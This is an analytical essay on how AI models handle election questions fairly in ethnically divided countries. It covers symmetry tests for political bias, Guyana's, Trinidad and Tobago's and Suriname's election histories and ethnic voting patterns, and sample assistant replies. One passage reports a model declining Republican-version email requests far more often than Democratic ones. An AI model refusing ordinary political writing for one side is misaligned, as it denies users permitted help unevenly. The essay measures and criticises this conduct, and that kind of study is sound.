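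Calm answers can also have unequal effects. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business article on Andy Hall's research into how people perceive slant in AI answers, a neutral stance can reinforce the status quo. Hall says there is "no clean solution to this." For a permanent minority, the status quo is exclusion from office. A reply that gives equal space to the government's record and the opposition's promises may leave out the fact that the opposition has no realistic way to win.

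According to Axios, some studies have found that models that stick to the facts can look biased when the facts favour one side. If P rigged past elections and Q did not, accurate answers to "What evidence is there that P rigged elections?" and the same question about Q should differ a great deal. Anthropic's grader is supposed to reward accuracy in explanations, so it might pass the pair. But it also checks for evidence of similar strength on both sides, which an honest model could not provide in this case.

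### What an average can hide

Anthropic's score counts every pair equally. Suppose a version for the invented country has 1,350 pairs, and five of its 150 topics concern a small group, C, that belongs to neither A nor B. With nine tasks per topic, those five topics make up 45 pairs. A model that failed all 45 and passed everything else would score 96.7%, higher than either Claude model scored in November 2025. Even a model that scored 99% could fail 13 pairs, which is enough to include all nine on one topic.

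Anthropic acknowledges that a better test might weight topics by how much they matter to the public. In the invented country, this could make things worse for C, since a small group's concerns rarely rank high nationally. Publishing separate results for each group would be a simpler remedy.

Separate results would still miss some mistreatment of C. Suppose the model writes one speech for P and one for Q, and both blame C for crime. If the speeches are equally persuasive, the pair passes, because comparing two answers can't reveal a fault they share.

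### What better prompts could fix

Some of the other gaps would close if people who know the country wrote the questions. They could replace American topics with local ones and add longer conversations, since Anthropic's test covers only one answer to one short prompt.

Companies could also test more typical requests. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which covers 250,000 conversations from one week, finds that only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude included a request for advice on how to vote. Users more often asked questions such as where candidates stood on an issue. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) also finds that most people wanted information, although they asked for help deciding much more often in judicial races and ballot measures. A test full of persuasive essays therefore measures responses to requests that most voters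 do not make. In the invented country, plain questions about what P did in office would be closer to normal use.

Testers could also use accounts with a history, because a blank account would not reveal a lean that comes from the assistant's memory of the user. Shortly before the midterms, 160 American ChatGPT users put the same election questions to their own accounts, with the memory feature on and off. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found that memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. This is a small effect from a preliminary analysis, and it came mainly from what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT recommended a vote outright in only 2 of 576 answers.

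No set of party-swapped prompts, however, would separate P from A or reveal a fault that appears in both answers. Those limits are inherent in comparing two sides. But Anthropic could change how refusals are scored without changing the prompts.

### Why symmetry tests are still worth running

Comparing two answers lets a marker test for even-handedness without deciding what a perfect answer looks like. To mark a single essay on P's record, the marker must decide how harsh it should be, and in a divided country each community will distrust the marker. Judging whether that essay and one on Q are alike still takes judgment, but it leaves less room for the marker's own taste.

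Symmetry tests also take little labour and are easy to repeat. Anthropic says that testing thousands of prompts by hand would have taken far too much labour. Because it has published its prompts and grading instructions, a university in Guyana or Fiji could use the same method with its own topics, and researchers have already reused the grading in an experiment covering 16 languages. Anyone who doubts a score can run the test again, though results vary somewhat between runs.

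The tests do find unequal treatment. The Stochastic Parrot asked GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, for Republican and Democratic versions of an email to a neighbour, ten times each. The model declined the Republican version seven times and the Democratic one once. In the invented country, if a model wrote P's leaflets but declined to write Q's, it would look to many people as if it had sided with A against B. A few dozen swapped prompts would be enough to detect this.

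## Guyana: when a statement about a party is heard as a statement about a people

Guyana closely resembles the invented country with parties P and Q. Either the PPP or the PNC has led every government there since 1957. But about three in ten Guyanese belong to neither of the two largest ethnic groups, and in September 2025 a three-month-old party pushed the PNC's alliance into third place.

### From one party to two

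After Britain abolished slavery, freed Africans bargained for better wages, and planters responded by bringing in indentured labourers, including about 239,000 Indians between 1838 and 1917 by Premdas's count. Edwards (2020), in *Ethnogenesis, Ethnicization and Ethnopolitics*, traces the formation of the Afro-Guyanese and Indo-Guyanese as groups to this competition for work. Many of the Indians who stayed farmed near the sugar estates, while Afro-Guyanese moved to the towns and into government service. By 1960 Africans made up 73.5% of the security forces and about 59% of primary school teachers, so a change of government could threaten Afro-Guyanese jobs far more than Indo-Guyanese ones.

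The country's first mass party, the PPP, nevertheless drew support from both groups. Cheddi Jagan, a dentist of Indian descent, and Forbes Burnham, a lawyer of African descent, led it to victory in 1953. Britain suspended the constitution that year, citing a communist threat, and the two men fell out in 1955. Burnham's wing became the PNC. The quarrel was partly about leadership and ideology, but over the next few elections most Indo-Guyanese voters stayed with Jagan and most Afro-Guyanese voters followed Burnham.

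Between 1962 and 1964, strikes and riots turned into killings between the two communities. Well over a hundred people died, and thousands fled villages where they were in the minority. Britain then introduced proportional representation for the 1964 election. The PPP still won the most votes, but the PNC formed a government with a smaller party. *Ballot Box and Tinderbox* (Liaras 2010) compared electoral reforms in Guyana and three other divided societies, and found that politicians and voters did not respond as theories of electoral design predict.

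The PNC stayed in office until 1992, through elections that most historians regard as rigged. The PPP won that year's free election and governed for the next 23 years. It now runs as the PPP/Civic (PPP/C), and the PNC leads an alliance called A Partnership for National Unity (APNU). In 2015 APNU and another party, the Alliance for Change (AFC), beat the PPP/C by about 4,500 votes.

The next election, in March 2020, nearly ended in fraud. Voting was orderly, according to *General and Regional Elections in Guyana* (2026), the final report of the Carter Center, an American group that observes elections. But the tallying of votes abruptly stopped, and officials announced fraudulent results that favoured the government. After court rulings, intervention by Caribbean governments and a national recount, Guyana had a credible result five months after the vote. The PPP/C had won by about 15,000 votes.

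An assistant that writes "officials announced false totals that favoured the government" accuses only a few officials, but "the PNC's people tried to steal the election" can sound like a charge against Afro-Guyanese in general.

### What changed in 2025

| Election | PPP/C | APNU | We Invest in Nationhood (WIN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 49.2%, 32 seats | 50.3%, 33 seats (with the AFC) | – |
| 2020 | 50.7%, 33 seats | 47.3%, 31 seats (with the AFC) | – |
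| 2025 | 55.3%, 36 seats | 17.8%, 12 seats | 24.9%, 16 seats |

Chabrol (2025) reported in *CONFIRMED* that the certified totals for 2025 were 242,497 votes for the PPP/C, 109,075 for WIN and 77,988 for APNU. The shares come from bne IntelliNews' *Guyana's ruling party declares victory in general election*. The last of the 65 seats went to the Forward Guyana Movement (FGM), another new party, which won about 4,300 votes according to Kaieteur News (2025).

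WIN had existed only since the end of May, as PoliticsNY's *Guyana elections* (2025) noted. Azruddin Mohamed, a businessman whom the United States had sanctioned in 2024 over alleged corruption, led the party in the campaign. LatinNews judged that WIN had ended a long duopoly. According to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Guyana 2025 Final Report*, WIN successfully presented itself as an alternative beyond ethnic lines.

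It is harder to establish who voted for WIN, because official results show where people voted but not their ethnicity. The PPP/C won about 9,000 more votes than in 2020, while WIN and APNU together won about 31,000 fewer than APNU and the AFC had that year. The simplest reading is that WIN mainly divided the old opposition vote. But the totals would be the same if WIN had taken some PPP/C voters and the PPP/C had gained others to replace them.

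WIN took control of the councils in Regions 7 and 10. In the 2012 census, Region 10 was 49% African, 40% mixed and less than 3% Indian, while Region 7 was 41% mixed and 37% Amerindian, the usual Guyanese term for Indigenous people (Guyana Bureau of Statistics, 2019). WIN clearly did not win either region on Indo-Guyanese votes. In Region 1, where about 65% of people were Amerindian, the Department of Public Information's *PPP/C leads in District One as GECOM announces declared results* gives the PPP/C 9,030 votes, WIN 5,716 and APNU only 469.

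So WIN broke the opposition half of the two-party pattern. The PPP/C's half survived, and its share of the vote grew.

### Is ethnic voting a myth?

In *Ethnic Voting*, the Guyanese essayist Haslyn Parris argues that theories of ethnic voting neither explain nor predict how Guyanese vote. He counts the idea that each election is an ethnic census among the "great malignant myths" of his lifetime. He accepts that ethnicity and party preference are correlated, but objects that ethnicity is a fuzzy category, that correlation does not show causation, and that people believe the theory partly because they hear it so often.

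Edwards takes the opposite view, writing that both groups consolidated behind their traditional parties in the 2015 national election and the 2016 local elections. Politicians also appealed openly to ethnic fears, and one party leader faced a court case over such appeals, which was thrown out. The Carter Center also describes a historical pattern of ethnic voting for the two main parties, but adds that this pattern may have weakened as the population changed.

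Census figures help to judge between them. In 2012 Guyana's population was 39.8% Indian, 29.2% African, 19.9% mixed and 10.5% Amerindian. The Indian share had been 52% in 1980. The 2012 figures are old, but the preliminary report of the 2022 census contains no ethnic data.

If every Indian and Amerindian voter backed the PPP/C, every African and mixed voter backed its main rival, and all groups voted at the same rate, the PPP/C would get 50.3% and its rival 49.1%. These figures are within two percentage points of both parties' results in 2015 and 2020, but they would put the wrong party first in 2015, are five points too low for the PPP/C in 2025, and leave out WIN. The pairing of groups is also a convenient guess, since nobody has shown that mixed voters all lean one way.

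Parris is therefore right that knowing the size of each group doesn't tell anyone who will win when a point or two decides an election. The 2025 result also shows that voting did not strictly follow ethnicity. If voters matched the 2012 population, Indo-Guyanese would have supplied only 72% of the PPP/C's votes even if they had all voted for it. If they made up 45% of voters because others stayed at home, the figure would be 81%, with nearly a fifth of the party's votes still coming from other groups.

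Some of those voters may have had ordinary reasons. In *PPP/C secures 2nd term with strong majority*, a column in a newspaper that EU observers call government-aligned, Cheong credits the win to the party's performance in office. The economy had grown by about 47% a year on average since oil production took off. The observers also reported misuse of state resources, and by mid-June the government had expanded a cash grant to more than 600,000 people.

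But Parris's title goes too far. He accepts the correlation, and ethnic voting can be real without turning elections into an ethnic census. His point about causes is a good reason for an assistant to report the pattern with dates and exceptions rather than explain it as loyalty to race. His point about repetition applies to assistants too, because if they tell Guyanese in millions of replies that they vote by race, some will conclude that their neighbours always will.

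### Voters can leave, but listeners may not notice

The companies' rules assume that supporters choose their party and can leave it, and the 2025 election supports this. If Afro-Guyanese voted at the same rate as everyone else, about four in ten Afro-Guyanese voters chose a party other than APNU, even if all of APNU's votes came from Afro-Guyanese. The share could be lower, because turnout fell most in districts that traditionally lean towards the opposition. But APNU's losses were far too large for its support to be fixed at birth.

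People could still leave their party to support WIN, but some were penalized for that political choice. The EU Election Observation Mission received reports that civil servants had been demoted or transferred after supporting WIN candidates. Banks also closed the accounts of more than 70 WIN members after the American sanctions on its leader.

Listeners can hear a statement about a party as a statement about an ethnic group, even when the speaker means only the party. A joke about gullible PNC supporters may hurt even an Afro-Guyanese woman who voted for WIN, because her neighbours don't know how she voted and may guess from her face that she supports the PNC.

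### Three ways to divide 600 words

The 2025 result also provides a way to test the assumption that a view's support shows how much attention it deserves. Suppose a user asks what Guyana's parties stand for and the assistant has 600 words. It could give the four parties in parliament equal space or divide the words in proportion to their votes. The last column divides them by the 2020 vote, as an assistant with old information might.

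| Party | Equal space | Space by 2025 vote | Space by 2020 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPP/C | 150 | 332 | 304 |
| WIN | 150 | 149 | 0 |
| APNU | 150 | 107 | 284 (with the AFC) |
| FGM | 150 | 6 | 0 |
| Others | 0 | 6 | 12 |

Equal space benefits FGM, which gets as much as a party with about 56 times its votes. It disadvantages the AFC, which was in government until 2020 but gets nothing because it lost its last seat. If the assistant included all six parties that stood, each would get 100 words.

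If assistants divide space by votes, the PPP/C gets more words than all the other parties together. Assistants would also say less about opposition parties if their supporters stayed at home out of despair. International IDEA's *Guyana* (2025) records a fall in turnout from 72.6% to 58.4%. The PPP/C won 55% of the vote, but only 32% of people on the electoral list, which included citizens living abroad, voted for it.

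WIN also shows that the amount of text about a party is a poor measure of how many people accept its views. Training data that ended in early 2025 would not mention the party. Later data would, but not necessarily in the party's own words. The EU observers studied the four most-followed Facebook pages of media outlets and influencers that leaned towards the PPP/C. Each published twice as many posts attacking WIN as WIN published in total. A model that learns about a new party mainly from material like this will learn more about the accusations than about the programme.

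The assistant could instead give equal space to ethnic groups. The table compares this with dividing the space by population.

| Group | Share in 2012 | Equal space | Space by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 39.8% | 150 | 239 |
| African | 29.2% | 150 | 176 |
| Mixed | 19.9% | 150 | 119 |
| Amerindian | 10.5% | 150 | 63 |
| Others | 0.5% | 0 | 3 |

If an assistant gives each ethnic group equal space, Amerindians gain the most and Indo-Guyanese lose the most. This could correct a neglect of Amerindians, whose concerns about land or remote villages may get a single line in a national comparison. Mixed Guyanese also gain space, but it is unclear what the assistant should write there, since they have no party of their own and there is little reason to expect them to share a political view.

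The result also depends on who counts as a group. If the assistant used all seven of the census's named categories, each would get about 86 words, and the country's 415 white residents would get as much space as its 297,493 Indians. A reply divided this way also has no obvious place for WIN, which campaigned on not belonging to any group, so the assistant would have to assign it to one.

Equal space for parties is the best starting point of the three, with two changes. The assistant should use votes or seats to decide which parties to include, but not how deeply to treat them. It should then check whether its chosen issues leave anyone out. For a user in Region 1, where a party's local strength is a better guide than its national history, that would mean a full comparison of the PPP/C and WIN, a shorter account of APNU, and some attention to village land and services.

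### "I am Afro-Guyanese, who should I vote for?"

A poor answer to this question would be that Afro-Guyanese have traditionally supported APNU, so it is probably the best fit. That turns a statistic into advice based on a protected trait, and it is also out of date. Refusing to discuss the subject would be little better, because the user may have a serious worry about how her community is treated. A better answer might read:

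> I won't choose a party for you, but I can help you compare them. Most Afro-Guyanese voters used to support the PNC and its alliance, APNU. That pattern seems to have weakened in 2025, and you don't have to follow it. In the 2025 campaign, the PPP/C emphasized infrastructure and jobs, APNU emphasized sharing oil revenue more fairly, and WIN presented itself as a community-focused alternative to the established parties. Smaller parties called for government reforms. Which election are you voting in, and what matters most to you? If you are worried about fair treatment in government hiring, I can explain what each party has promised and what it has done in office.

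The assistant should give users of every ethnicity the same account of the parties. An Indo-Guyanese user who asked the same question should get the same answer, apart from the sentence about past voting. For an Amerindian user, the assistant could use that sentence to explain that all the main parties saw Indigenous voters as an important part of the electorate in 2025.

If the user then asks about each party's record, the assistant should say that WIN has never been in national government, and should not fill the gap with criticisms from WIN's opponents. If she asks about the main criticisms of each party, it should mention the sanctions on Mohamed alongside the PPP/C's use of state resources and the fraudulent results of 2020. It should also check recent news, since legal and political facts about a new party can change quickly.

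### A message for one group

Suppose a PPP/C volunteer asks for a WhatsApp message warning Indian voters in Region 6 that APNU will give their jobs to Africans. It would be better for the assistant to decline to write the ethnic threat and offer a message to everyone in the region about the PPP/C's record on jobs, with claims that readers can check. Writing the warning and offering an equally alarming one for APNU would be a poor response.

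The offer has a weakness, however, because Region 6 was 66% Indian in 2012, so a message to "everyone in Region 6" goes mostly to Indo-Guyanese. A message to Region 1 goes mostly to Amerindians, and one to Region 10 reaches almost no Indo-Guyanese. A rule that blocks requests naming an ethnic group would stop the first request but allow the same threat if the volunteer named only the region. The assistant therefore has to judge the content as well as the audience. For example, it can check whether the volunteer could read the message aloud in Region 10 without frightening or insulting the people there.

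Checking for offensive words is not enough. The Carter Center (2025) noted racially charged rhetoric by party officials and leaders in the last days of the campaign. Guyana's Ethnic Relations Commission issued 313 warnings over offensive online content, according to Kaieteur News' *Online spaces become the primary arena for racial and ethnic violations* (2026). Of these, 83 were for stand-alone racial slurs and 77 were for intolerant, prejudiced or insensitive remarks, which are harder to detect.

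Kaieteur News' *ERC seeks public feedback on ethnic glossary as constitutional reform advances* (2026) reports that the commission has since drafted a glossary of ethnically sensitive terms and asked for public comment. An assistant could use the glossary to avoid some insults, but a list of words is unlikely to flag a phrase like "its supporters". Some parties have also doubted the commission's impartiality, which is partly why APNU and FGM refused to sign its code of conduct for parties in 2025.

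Campaigners and critics used AI in that election. The EU observers found misleading AI-generated videos, as well as AI voiceovers that hid the identity of people who criticised the president. Police had arrested several people for online posts in the previous two years, so the voiceovers may have protected some speakers. For this reason, a ban on all synthetic political speech would be too broad. The observers' chapter on social media does not link the AI material to ethnic appeals.

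An assistant that refuses to write ethnic propaganda can still discuss a group's interests. During the campaign a young toshao, the leader of an Indigenous village, used his Facebook page to compare every party's promises to Indigenous communities. An assistant could make the same comparison for any voter who asked, and leave the choice to them.

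## Trinidad and Tobago and Suriname: when ethnicity explains only part of the vote

As in Guyana, ethnicity helps predict the vote in Trinidad and Tobago and in Suriname. But many people in these two countries vote across ethnic lines or don't vote, and the party that won the most seats in Suriname in 2025 does not depend on a single ethnic group. An assistant that generalizes from Guyana could wrongly treat every voter as a member of an ethnic bloc.

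### Trinidad and Tobago's parties and voters

In Trinidad and Tobago, the People's National Movement (PNM) draws most of its support from people of African descent, and the United National Congress (UNC) from people of Indian descent. In the 2011 census, 35% of the population was Indian, 34% African and 23% mixed, so neither party can win a majority with its own group alone. The mixed group includes people of both African and Indian ancestry, whom Trinidadians call "dougla". Yet Geer observes in *Race, Politics and History in a Survey of Contemporary Ethnographic Writing* that Trinidadians of every group speak of race as inborn when they define themselves.

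The PNM governed from 1956 to 1986. In 1995 the UNC's Basdeo Panday became the first prime minister of Indian descent. Premdas, in *Ethnicity and Elections in The Caribbean*, argues that the change alarmed people because each community saw the other's control of government as a threat to its welfare. For many years, he writes, one community had filled the state with its supporters and kept most resources for itself. But power has changed hands several times since, so neither group is a permanent minority.

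| Election | PNM | UNC | Other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 46.0%, 26 seats | 29.9%, 15 seats | Congress of the People (COP): 22.7%, no seats |
| 2010 | 39.5%, 12 seats | 43.7%, 21 seats | COP: 14.1%, 6 seats; a Tobago party: 2 seats |
| 2015 | 51.7%, 23 seats | 39.6%, 17 seats | COP: 6.0%, 1 seat |
| 2020 | 49.1%, 22 seats | 47.1%, 19 seats | No seats |
| 2025 | 36.2%, 13 seats | 54.0%, 26 seats | Tobago People's Party (TPP): 2.2%, 2 seats |

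Each of the 41 constituencies elects one member, so a party whose voters are spread out can win many votes but few seats. The COP broke away from the UNC and, according to Stabroek News' *In the Diaspora* (2008), attacked the country's tradition of ethnic voting. It won 148,345 votes in 2007 but no seats. The TPP won only 13,857 votes in 2025 but took both of Tobago's seats. An assistant that chose which parties to describe by seats alone would have left out the COP in 2007, while choosing by national votes alone might now leave out the TPP, even though it represents all of Tobago.

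### How much ethnicity explains

In *The Sociology of Voting Behaviour in Trinidad*, Raymond compared four possible influences on the 2010 vote, using multiple regression to estimate how much each factor adds to a prediction when the others stay constant. Ethnicity was the strongest predictor, followed by socioeconomic position and religion, then gender.

The UNC won that election leading a five-party coalition that included the COP and parties led by people of African descent. Ethnicity was therefore the best of Raymond's predictors even when a multiethnic coalition won. But a ranking of predictors doesn't show how often ethnicity alone would correctly predict a person's vote. Religion also overlaps with ethnicity, since few Hindus are of African descent, so their separate effects are hard to measure.

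*UWI lecturer on 2011 census* (John-Lall, 2013) quotes a UNC minister who called race-based voting an "illusion" and put its influence at less than 5%. This is hard to reconcile with Raymond's result.

Kirk Meighoo, the UNC's public relations officer, makes a better case in *Racial rivalry does not define Trinidad and Tobago politics*. He accepts that racism and ethnic voting exist, but points out that in 1986, 1995 and 2010 parties led by people of African descent joined a largely Indian party to remove the PNM from office or keep it out. A simple contest between Africans and Indians would not have produced those alliances.

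However, party leaders made the alliances, and their voters did not always keep supporting them. In Guyana Chronicle's *The Trinidad and Tobago Elections*, political scientist David Hinds describes how the 2010 coalition lost its prominent African members until many people of African descent saw it as an Indian government. In his view, the 2015 election was an ethnic competition again.

Meighoo prefers the economist Lloyd Best's scheme, which divides the country into nine "tribes". Three are African, three are Indian (Hindus, Christians and Muslims), and the others are Tobagonians, "French Creoles" and a mixed group of "nowherians". This is more realistic than a division into two blocs. But nine groups with shifting loyalties can be made to fit almost any result afterwards, and Meighoo uses them only to explain past elections.

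In *Elections, Identity and Ethnic Conflict in the Caribbean*, Premdas (2004) warned of an "antagonistic ethnic monster" beneath Trinidad's political peace. But governments have since lost power in 2010, 2015 and 2025 without riots between Indo-Trinidadians and Afro-Trinidadians.

### The change of government in April 2025

The PNM entered the election of 28 April 2025 in a weak position. The country had recorded more than 600 murders in 2024, the most in its history. Prime Minister Keith Rowley had resigned in March, and his successor, Stuart Young, had been in office for six weeks. The UNC, led by Kamla Persad-Bissessar, won 26 seats.

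The PNM received almost 100,000 fewer votes than in 2020, while the UNC received only about 25,000 more. Turnout fell to 54%. The most likely explanation is that many PNM supporters stayed at home, although the totals alone aren't enough to prove it.

*Sitting on the Fence*, a study of Trinidad's swing voters, portrays the two main groups as loyal to their own parties, leaving a mixed minority to decide elections. That fits the importance of marginal seats, where a small shift in votes can change the winner. Before the 2025 election, the political scientist Hamid Ghany polled 11 marginal constituencies in Trinidad with 1,650 questionnaires and found the UNC ahead 45% to 30%.

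But the PNM also lost ground in seats that had seemed safe. Its lead in Arima fell from 40 percentage points in 2020 to 5. In Toco/Sangre Grande, a PNM lead of 19 points became a UNC lead of 13. Officials had redrawn 16 constituencies, so comparisons with 2020 are rough, but swing voters alone are unlikely to explain changes this large. Loyal supporters can also decide an election by staying home, and an assistant that describes only two blocs and the swing voters between them would leave this out.

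Some well-known people changed sides too. Dinesh Rambally, a Hindu pandit and former UNC member of parliament, backed the PNM. John Jeremie, a former PNM minister, backed the UNC and became its attorney general. Phillip Watts, who had chaired the PNM's executive in La Horquetta/Talparo, won that seat for the UNC.

### Suriname's many parties

Menke's *The Performance and Sustainability of the Standard System of Political Democracy* contrasts Guyana, which comes close to a system where the winning party governs for everyone, with Suriname, where the leaders of several groups govern together. Both countries use proportional representation, so the voting system cannot explain the whole difference.

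In Suriname's 2012 census, Hindustanis were 27% of the population, Maroons 22%, Creoles 16%, Javanese 14% and mixed people 13%. No group could win outright if everyone voted along ethnic lines.

Guyana and Suriname also choose presidents differently. In Guyana, the candidate of the list with the most votes becomes president, even without a majority. In Suriname, the National Assembly elects the president by a two-thirds majority, or 34 of 51 members. If nobody reaches 34, a larger assembly that includes local councillors decides by simple majority. A party that wants the presidency in Suriname therefore has good reason to look for partners.

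| Party | Community it began by representing | Seats in 2020 | Seats in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Democratic Party (NDP) | None | 16 | 18 |
| Progressive Reform Party (VHP) | Hindustanis | 20 | 17 |
| National Party of Suriname (NPS) | Creoles | 3 | 6 |
| General Liberation and Development Party (ABOP) | Maroons | 8 | 6 |
| Pertjajah Luhur (PL) | Javanese | 2 | 2 |
| Brotherhood and Unity in Politics (BEP) | Maroons | 2 | 1 |
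| Alternative 2020 (A20) | None | 0 | 1 |

The election of 25 May 2025 was the first in which the whole country formed one constituency. The old districts had given thinly populated areas extra seats, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. After the vote, the NDP formed a coalition with every party except the VHP. The coalition had exactly 34 seats, and in July the assembly elected the NDP's Jennifer Geerlings-Simons as the country's first female president.

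The NDP won 35% of the seats, and no ethnic group makes up that large a share of the population. Seats follow votes fairly closely when the whole country is one constituency, so the party almost certainly drew votes from several groups. It did even better in 2015, winning an outright majority with 26 seats.

The NDP grew out of the military government of the 1980s and accused the older parties of dividing the country. While governing in the 2010s, it introduced a minimum wage and wider health insurance, which could appeal to poorer voters of any ethnic group. *The decline of ethnic voting patterns in plural societies*, a case study of Suriname, links weaker ethnic loyalties to a deeper change, "Creolization", in which several groups gradually take on a shared culture. It expects something similar in Trinidad. The study relies on fieldwork, which can show how loyalties weaken but is less suited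 to measuring how many voters switched parties.

An assistant should not assume that a party with ethnically mixed support is more democratic than its rivals. The NDP's founder, Desi Bouterse, led a military coup, and a court later convicted him over the murder of 15 opponents in 1982. The NDP's success also did not give every group's traditional party a share of power, since the VHP, whose base is the country's largest ethnic group, is alone in opposition.

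The VHP also shows why an assistant should distinguish between whom a party appeals to and who votes for it. Its initials once stood for "United Hindustani Party", but it changed its name in 1973 and now presents itself as a party for everyone. It won a third of the seats in 2025. If voters matched the 2012 census, Hindustanis could have supplied only just over a quarter of the total vote, even if they had all chosen the VHP.

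### What to compare when programmes are close

The companies assume in their rules that parties differ over policies, and in these countries they do to some extent. In 2025 the UNC promised to raise public workers' pay, protect pensions and reopen Petrotrin, the state oil company whose refinery the PNM had closed. Young replied that the country could not afford it. The parties have also disagreed over Venezuela since Persad-Bissessar publicly supported American military strikes in the Caribbean. In Suriname, the NDP attacked the spending cuts that the VHP-led government had made under an International Monetary Fund loan programme.

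The parties do disagree on these points, but they don't hold opposed philosophies. Observers usually place both the PNM and the UNC near the centre-left. Surinamese parties of all kinds promised to share the benefits of offshore oil, which companies expect to start pumping in 2028. A voter who reads only a list of positions will learn that every party favours jobs, safer streets and honest government, but not which party is likely to deliver them or whether people like her will get a fair chance at a public job.

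Trust explains much of the vote that ethnicity alone does not. The Trinidad & Tobago Guardian reported on a poll that asked who would make the better prime minister and broke down the answers by ethnicity. One analyst concluded that "people trust people who look like them". Respondents may also have been naming the leader of the party they already supported. In either case, an assistant can help by giving voters something to judge besides the leader's appearance.

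That means comparing what each party has done in office. *Unraveling Race, Politics, and Gender in Trinidad and Tobago's Economic Development* (Khadan and Ruprah, 2024) uses records that would suit this comparison. It breaks down changes in public employment by race, compares government contracts under different administrations from 2007 to 2021, and uses budget documents from four years of UNC government (2011–2014) and four years of PNM government (2016–2019). Comparing periods of equal length is sensible because the PNM has governed for much longer and would otherwise have more failures and achievements on its record.

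| Voter's question | What the assistant could compare | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who got public jobs? | Hiring by ethnic group under each government | Groups may apply at different rates |
| Who got contracts? | Winners, prices and number of bidders | A contractor's surname is not evidence of favouritism |
| Did the party keep its promises? | Pledges against later laws and spending | Oil and gas income rises and falls |
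| Was it corrupt? | Audits, charges and court rulings | Opponents' accusations are easier to find than rulings |

Assistants should take particular care with hiring figures. Suppose a government gives 600 of 1,000 posts to members of one group. This looks like favouritism if the group is 35% of the population, but not if it also supplied 60% of the qualified applicants. An assistant that knows the group's share of the population but not its share of qualified applicants should say so and avoid the word "favoured".

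A comparison of parties' records can also cover campaign remarks that appear in no manifesto. Before a Tobago election in 2013, the PNM's Hilton Sandy told a rally, "There is a ship at Calcutta waiting to sail to Tobago," and urged people to stop it by voting PNM. According to Global Voices' *Trinidad & Tobago promotes equality, but politicians often can't resist talking race* (2019), some voters thought the remark would hurt him, while others dismissed it as something everybody does. If a user asks about race in campaigns, an assistant should report who said this and when. It should not present the speech as PNM policy, or look for a weaker UNC remark to make the reply seem balanced.

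### "I'm a Mohammed from Arima. Which party suits me?"

An assistant could be wrong at each step if it reasons that Mohammed is an Indian name, that Indians vote UNC, and that the UNC is therefore the answer. Many Trinidadians called Mohammed are Muslims of Indian descent, but the country also has Muslims of African descent, and some people take the name by marriage. In Best's scheme, Muslims were among the groups that stayed with the PNM even in its heavy defeat of 1986. In Barataria/San Juan in 2025, both parties ran candidates with Muslim names, and the UNC's Saddam Hosein defeated the PNM's Muhammad Yunus Ibrahim.

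Some invented figures show how little the surname would add. Suppose 36% of voters are Indian, and that 75% of them and 42% of everyone else vote UNC. This gives the UNC 54%, as in 2025. If 80% of voters called Mohammed are Indian, the UNC's share among them is

0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.42 = 0.684.

The assistant would name the wrong party for almost a third of these voters. Someone who ignored the surname and always guessed UNC would be right 54% of the time. Both calculations leave out people who don't vote. In 2025, 46% of registered voters abstained, 29% voted for the UNC and 19% voted for the PNM.

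A voter's home town is no better as a clue. The PNM won Arima by 49.8% to 44.9%, so guessing that someone from there votes PNM would be wrong about half the time.

In Suriname the same reasoning could fail even more often. PL, the main party with a Javanese base, won 4% of the seats in 2025, although Javanese people were 14% of the population in 2012. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, at least two-thirds of them probably chose another party.

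Better data would not make the guess fair. The user asked which party suits her, and that can't be determined from how people with similar names vote. A neighbour with the surname Joseph and the same job and worries would get a different recommendation because of presumed ancestry, and OpenAI's fairness rule forbids such differences in treatment. The user would probably not know why she got her recommendation, because the assistant need never mention ethnicity.

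A better answer might read:

> I can't tell from your surname which party suits you. In Arima, you could choose between the PNM, the UNC, the Patriotic Front, the National Transformation Alliance and the National Coalition for Transformation in the 2025 general election. The PNM won the seat by 699 votes. Nationally, the UNC promised higher public-sector pay, secure pensions and the reopening of Petrotrin. The PNM argued that the country couldn't afford those promises. What would you most like a government to do, or to stop doing? If you're concerned about crime, corruption or who gets public jobs, I can compare what happened under each party.

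The assistant should give Joseph the same reply. If the user then says she is worried about how the state treats Muslims, the assistant can discuss that, because she raised it herself.

An assistant can freely use a voter's home town for practical matters, such as working out which parties are on her ballot. The UNC put up no candidates in Tobago in 2025, so a reply to a voter in Scarborough that compared only the PNM and the UNC would include a party she could not vote for and leave out the party that won there.

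## Fiji: when the parties dispute the neutral word itself

In Guyana and Trinidad, an assistant can often avoid offence by being more specific, for example by writing "the minister" instead of "its supporters". That is harder in Fiji, where people disagree about the word for a citizen. By law, all citizens are called Fijians and indigenous people are called iTaukei, but many iTaukei regard "Fijian" as the name of their own people.

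### From separate rolls to a single roll

Between 1879 and 1916, British colonial rulers brought roughly 60,000 indentured labourers from India to Fiji. Their descendants, the Indo-Fijians, outnumbered the indigenous iTaukei by the 1940s, but many emigrated after 1987. In the 2007 census, 57% of the population was iTaukei and 37% Indo-Fijian.

For decades Fiji had communal seats, in which voters enrolled by ethnic group and elected a member of their own group.

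| Constitution | Seats in the lower house | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 52: 22 for indigenous Fijians, 22 for Indians, 8 for others | Two coups in 1987 |
| 1990 | 70: 37 for indigenous Fijians, 27 for Indians, 6 for others | Parliament replaced it in 1997 |
| 1997 | 71: 46 communal, 25 open to anyone | The president abolished it in 2009 |
| 2013 | 50 at first, none reserved for any group | Still in force |

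Communal seats encouraged parties to outbid each other within their own ethnic group. In April 1977 the Fijian Nationalist Party took about a quarter of the indigenous vote from the governing Alliance Party, which lost its majority. The 1997 constitution introduced preferential voting, which was meant to counter this by rewarding parties that sought votes across groups.

Fiji has had four coups. In April 1987 a coalition with mostly Indo-Fijian support won an election under Timoci Bavadra, who was indigenous. A month later Sitiveni Rabuka, then an army officer, overthrew it in the name of indigenous rights, and in September he staged another coup. In 2000 gunmen led by George Speight, also invoking indigenous rights, held Mahendra Chaudhry, the first Indo-Fijian prime minister, hostage for 56 days. In 2006 the military commander, Frank Bainimarama, removed a government with mainly indigenous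 support, accusing it of corruption and racially divisive policies.

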